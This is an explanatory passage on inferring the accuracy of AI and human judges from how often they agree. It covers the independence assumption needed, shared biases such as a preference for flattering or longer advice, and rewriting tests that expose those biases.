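If every pair of judges agrees 68% of the time, each judge's accuracy must be either 80% or 20%. A company confident that its judges do better than chance can conclude, without any trusted labels, that they are right 80% of the time.

But three judges who detect flattery with 80% accuracy also agree 68% of the time. If half of the advice is flattering and flattery is unrelated to soundness, they are right about soundness only half the time. The company therefore needs two assumptions that agreement can't establish. Each judge must do better than chance on the target itself, and for advice of a given quality, one judge's verdict must not help to predict another's:

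P(verdict 1, verdict 2 | target) = P(verdict 1 | target) × P(verdict 2 | target)

Separate conversations stop judges from copying each other, but their errors won't be independent unless they also have different evidence and different biases. A second language model reads the same account of the quarrel and may have learned similar tastes from similar text. The man's brother knows things the account left out, and his mistakes are more likely to come from resentment than from a liking for polished writing. Whether the two men are still speaking a year later doesn't depend on either judge's opinion, but it is only a partial sign of good advice.

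The company can also test for particular shared errors by rewriting advice to be longer or more flattering without changing what it recommends. If all the judges then rate it higher, they share a bias, and the company can see this without knowing how good the advice was. The test covers only the features that someone thinks to change. To measure how much the judges' errors overlap in general, as *SynthAVE* did for labels on shopping products, the company would need some cases with known answers.
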